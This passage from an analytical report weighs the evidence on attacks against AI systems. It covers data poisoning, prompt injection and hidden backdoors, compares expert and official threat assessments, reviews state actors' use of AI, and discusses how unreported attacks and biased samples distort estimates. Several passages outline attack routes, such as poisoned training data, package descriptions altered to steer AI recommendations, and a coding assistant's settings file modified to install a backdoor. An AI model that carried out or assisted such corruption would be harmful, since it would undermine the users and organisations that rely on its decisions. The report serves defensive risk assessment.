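The results also depend on how the test is set up. Success rates varied widely between models in the search experiment by Chen, Ren and colleagues, and between chatbot audits that worded their questions differently. A fixed list of attacks may understate the danger, because a real attacker can keep revising his text until it works. Tests overstate the danger when they give the model the planted page directly.

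Testing a model by itself may miss the weakest part of the product. According to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*, Google argued in a May 2026 report that the most advanced models remain hard to compromise directly, but that the plug-ins, connectors and outside tools around them have become increasingly vulnerable. A company could connect a model with an excellent test score to a plug-in that nobody has tested.

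### Two expert ratings compared

Experts can consider actors who have never been caught and attacks that nobody has tested. But their ratings are informed opinions, only as good as the evidence and reasoning behind them. Banerjee and Aarne and Hershkovitz have both assessed who might attack AI systems, and their lists overlap less than one might expect.

| Actor | Banerjee and Aarne | Hershkovitz |
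|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely to carry out an attack | Listed, at the top of the range |
| Contractors and proxies of states | Not a separate type | Listed |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | "Uniquely dangerous" |
| Terrorists | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed | Not a separate type |
| Criminals after money | Not a top candidate | Listed |
| Competing companies | Not rated | Listed, "increasingly relevant" |
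| Activists and amateurs | Not rated | Listed as two types |
| Suppliers of models | Not rated | Listed, sometimes as unwitting carriers |
| AI systems with goals of their own | Probably not yet capable | Not listed |

Banerjee and Aarne rate how likely each actor is to attack the most advanced models. They compare the skill an attack requires with the actor's resources and motives, and consider what the actor would face if caught. Terrorists, for example, have small budgets and modest skills, so Banerjee and Aarne expect them to stick to crude poisoning of public datasets.

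Hershkovitz lists the actors who could plausibly poison any kind of AI system, along with their motives and capabilities, but does not rate how likely each one is to do so. An actor such as a criminal gang can therefore appear on his list and still rank low when threats are ordered by likelihood.

Neither assessment has many real attacks to work from. Banerjee and Aarne argue mostly from incentives and from the older cyber operations. Hershkovitz cites more sources, but some only weakly support his claims. He bases his statement that criminals rent out poisoning as a service partly on a web article about its "business model", and his account of states partly on Conti's proposal for American poisoning operations, which is poor evidence of what any state has done. He also writes that several recent incidents have been traced to contractors working for states, but he cites mainly technical papers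 and surveys for this, one of them from 2017.

Both assessments also rely on Souly and colleagues' experiment with 250 poisoned documents, so they don't independently confirm that poisoning takes little material. The poisoning in that experiment made models produce gibberish. If the result doesn't hold for poisoning meant to steer decisions, both assessments are wrong about how much material it takes.

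Neither gives probabilities, and they would have struggled to, because a probability requires a defined event and a period of time. Banerjee and Aarne don't specify a period, so "moderately likely" could mean 5% a year, which adds up to about 40% over ten years if each year is independent, or it could mean 40% next year. They also describe states as likely to "execute" attacks and terrorists as likely to "attempt" them, which are different events.

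With almost no confirmed attacks on advanced models, a numerical estimate would mostly have been a guess stated more precisely. Banerjee and Aarne wanted to persuade the US government to fund defences, and a ranking was enough for that. A ranking is much less useful to an insurer, who has to set a price.

### What official assessments say

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre combined classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources in its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The report expresses likelihood on a standard government scale, where "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95% and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%.

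Most of the assessment concerns attackers who use AI to break into computers, and it explicitly excludes influence operations. Only one of its six main judgements is primarily about attacks on AI systems. That judgement is that attackers will almost certainly exploit the growing number of AI systems connected to companies' data and equipment, and that prompt injection and supply-chain attacks can already help them do so.

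The NCSC can be almost certain of that judgement because it would be true if any attacker exploited any AI system. A hospital can't use it to work out whether anyone will tamper with its glove orders. The NCSC is also mainly concerned with attackers who use an AI system to get into other systems, which may not involve corrupting a decision. David C's later article for the same agency doesn't estimate how often attackers will use prompt injection.

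Other official bodies have tended to emphasise attackers' use of AI. The US intelligence community judged in its March 2025 threat assessment that the Chinese military probably plans to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported in October 2025 that AI-supported phishing made up more than 80% of observed social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about 100 experts with the backing of 30 countries, has no separate category for corrupting someone else's AI system. It divides malicious use of AI into fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical attacks.

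CISA's 2026 alert about hacking tools that contain AI agents continues the pattern. The clearest exception is the warning from China's Ministry of State Security about AI poisoning.

### What states have been seen doing with AI

In October 2026 TrendAI reviewed how groups aligned with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran use AI. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* describes the main cases:

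- Hackers linked to Russia used AI in a spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly Ukrainian and European government bodies, defence organisations and drone makers.
- North Koreans changed their faces on camera and had language models answer technical questions in job interviews.
- An Iranian group used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and electricity grids, and an Iranian influence operation wrote posts for accounts that pretended to belong to residents of Britain and other countries.
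- A group linked to China made comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills.

In all these cases the attackers used AI as a tool against people or ordinary computer systems. The Russian campaign came closest to corrupting an AI-driven decision, because its AI agents kept rebuilding malware until security software no longer detected it. If that software relied on machine learning, as many such products do, the hackers were getting an automated check to make the wrong decision.

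ESET, another security company, found a similar pattern. It tracked state-linked and similar groups from April to September 2026 and saw them use AI mainly to speed up laborious tasks such as writing malware and building fake websites, according to BNT News' *Изкуственият интелект отваря нови възможности за кибератаки, предупреждават експерти* (2026).

When attackers target AI companies and their models, they mostly seem to want to steal. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) mentions attempts to obtain companies' models, source code, prompts and research. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* adds that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Anthropic's Claude millions of queries. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which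 is called distillation, copies the stronger model's abilities without changing that model.

There are exceptions. DCNews reports that a group called TeamPCP altered the descriptions of free software packages so that AI tools would recommend malicious ones to programmers. This is a clear case of a corrupted recommendation, although the report doesn't link the group to a state. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a North Korean group that changed a settings file of Claude Code, a programming assistant, so that starting the assistant installed a backdoor on the user's computer. These attackers used an AI tool to gain access to the computer and didn't need to influence any of the tool's choices.

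Most of the state activity documented in these reports involves using AI rather than corrupting it, but this doesn't show that most state activity does. TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats* examines why state-aligned groups adopt AI, so it would naturally focus on groups that had adopted it. Similarly, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers "adversarial misuse of AI". An AI company can also see a hacker's requests to its chatbot, but its logs wouldn't show a poisoned document in a ministry's files.

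### What silence proves

Whether the public would have heard by now if states were corrupting other governments' AI systems depends on how likely such an attack was in the first place and how likely it was to become public.

Let p be the chance, before any news, that a hidden attack has taken place, and let d be the chance that people would have noticed and reported it. The public hears nothing if there was no attack, which has a probability of 1 − p, or if an attack went unnoticed, which has a probability of p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd. The chance that there was an attack, given that nobody has heard of one, is therefore:

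**Chance of an attack after silence = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

In an example with invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 ministries have a corrupted AI system, so p is 0.2. If one corruption in ten comes to light (d = 0.1), the public learns of 20 of them. The other 980 ministries seem fine, but 180 of those (about 18%) are corrupted. If eight in ten come to light (d = 0.8), 840 ministries seem fine and 40 of those (about 5%) are corrupted. The absence of a reported corruption therefore hardly changes the estimate for a ministry when attacks are hard to notice, but cuts it by about three-quarters when they are easy to notice.

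A lack of reported attacks also does little to settle disagreements about attacks that are hard to notice. The table shows what people with different starting estimates should believe when none are reported.

| Estimate before (p) | After silence if d = 0.1 | After silence if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% | 17% |

Someone who starts at 50% and someone who starts at 1% will still be far apart after years without news if d stays low.

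The value of d varies a lot between routes of attack. Anyone can search the public web for hidden instructions, so a large wave of them would probably attract attention. Poisoned training data is much harder to find. In experiments Hershkovitz cites, less than 1% of the data was poisoned, and detectors often scored well below 50% on both precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples they flagged). Defenders also usually have no clean version of the model to compare with the suspect one.

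Even a good detector doesn't guarantee a high d, because somebody has to run it and publish the result. If developers check half their models, catch 40% of the corrupted ones they check and disclose half of what they catch, d is only 0.1. Governments may disclose a smaller share. An intelligence service that finds a backdoor in its own army's software has good reason to keep quiet so that the attacker doesn't learn of the discovery.

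Attacks can also go unexplained for a long time, as fast16 did. A backdoor that has never been triggered gives its victims nothing to notice. The lack of news about backdoors in recent military models is therefore very weak evidence that there are none.

Reports on automated hacking show how quickly a lack of observed attacks can end. In May 2025 the NCSC thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely to develop by 2027. In September 2026 Google said that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. About ten weeks later, according to Hindustan Times, Google described a framework that analysed and exploited software flaws without a human in the loop, and linked it to activity against French websites. The framework may have handled only part of each attack, so the later report doesn't necessarily refute the earlier statements. Even so,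 the lack of sightings in September turned out to be a poor sign that such tools were years away.

### Biases in the published evidence

Much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection, which gives them a reason to emphasize the threat. TrendAI's announcement of its findings for the first half of 2026 also advertises its security products. Google Cloud, which sells security services, told readers to expect "a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems" but gave no figure. AI and hardware companies have a reason to play down threats to their own products, as Nvidia did with the Eclypsium demonstration.

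Findings from companies with a commercial interest can still be true, and some of these companies also publish findings that make the threat look smaller. TrendAI has said that AI makes attacks faster and larger but that the weaknesses attackers exploit have hardly changed. Such findings deserve more weight than forecasts that help sell a company's products, because the company gains little from publishing them.

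Crude attacks are the easiest to find, so they dominate the samples. If there are 90 crude attacks and 10 careful ones, and investigators find half of the crude ones and a tenth of the careful ones, they will have 45 crude attacks and one careful one. They may conclude that only about 2% of attacks are careful, when the true figure is 10%. Google's scan of the public web probably has this bias.

Reports also make it hard to tell attempted attacks from successful ones. Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) describes an attack that TrendAI analysed in October 2026, in which 44 AI agents shared the work of breaking into networks, stealing data and writing reports. The attackers probed at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI confirmed serious breaches at only some of these organisations and found no evidence of success against many of the others.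 The headline "19 organisations attacked" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean 19 break-ins.

A large percentage rise can come from a small number of attacks. A company that finds three attacks one year and six the next can report a 100% increase. But even if the true rate hadn't changed, nine attacks would split at least that unevenly between the two years about half the time. A rise from 300 to 600 would almost never happen by chance if the attacks were independent. Without the totals, outsiders can't tell whether the rise in Google's web scan is more like the first case or the second.

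Some cases get counted more than once. TrendAI's October review combines its own research with other people's, and its account of a Russian spying campaign came from a report by Anthropic. A reader who sees the campaign in both documents and in a newspaper could easily mistake it for three campaigns.

Attribution is uncertain even in cases that investigators have studied closely. The attack with 44 agents was one of three that TrendAI analysed together, and the attackers in all three worked in simplified Chinese. TrendAI couldn't establish whether they were the same people, and cautioned that language alone isn't enough to determine where attackers are or whom they work for. In one of the three attacks, TrendAI had no direct evidence even that AI was used, but inferred it with high confidence from the style of the scripts. The 44 agents ran on CyberStrikeAI, a free program that anyone can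 use, so finding it on a server does little to help investigators identify who put it there.

Doubtful attributions can also reinforce the expectations behind them. If analysts expect a certain state to be responsible, they may attribute ambiguous cases to it, and the longer list of cases then seems to justify a higher rating for that state the following year. An actor nobody suspects, such as a competitor or an allied government, would benefit from the same habit.
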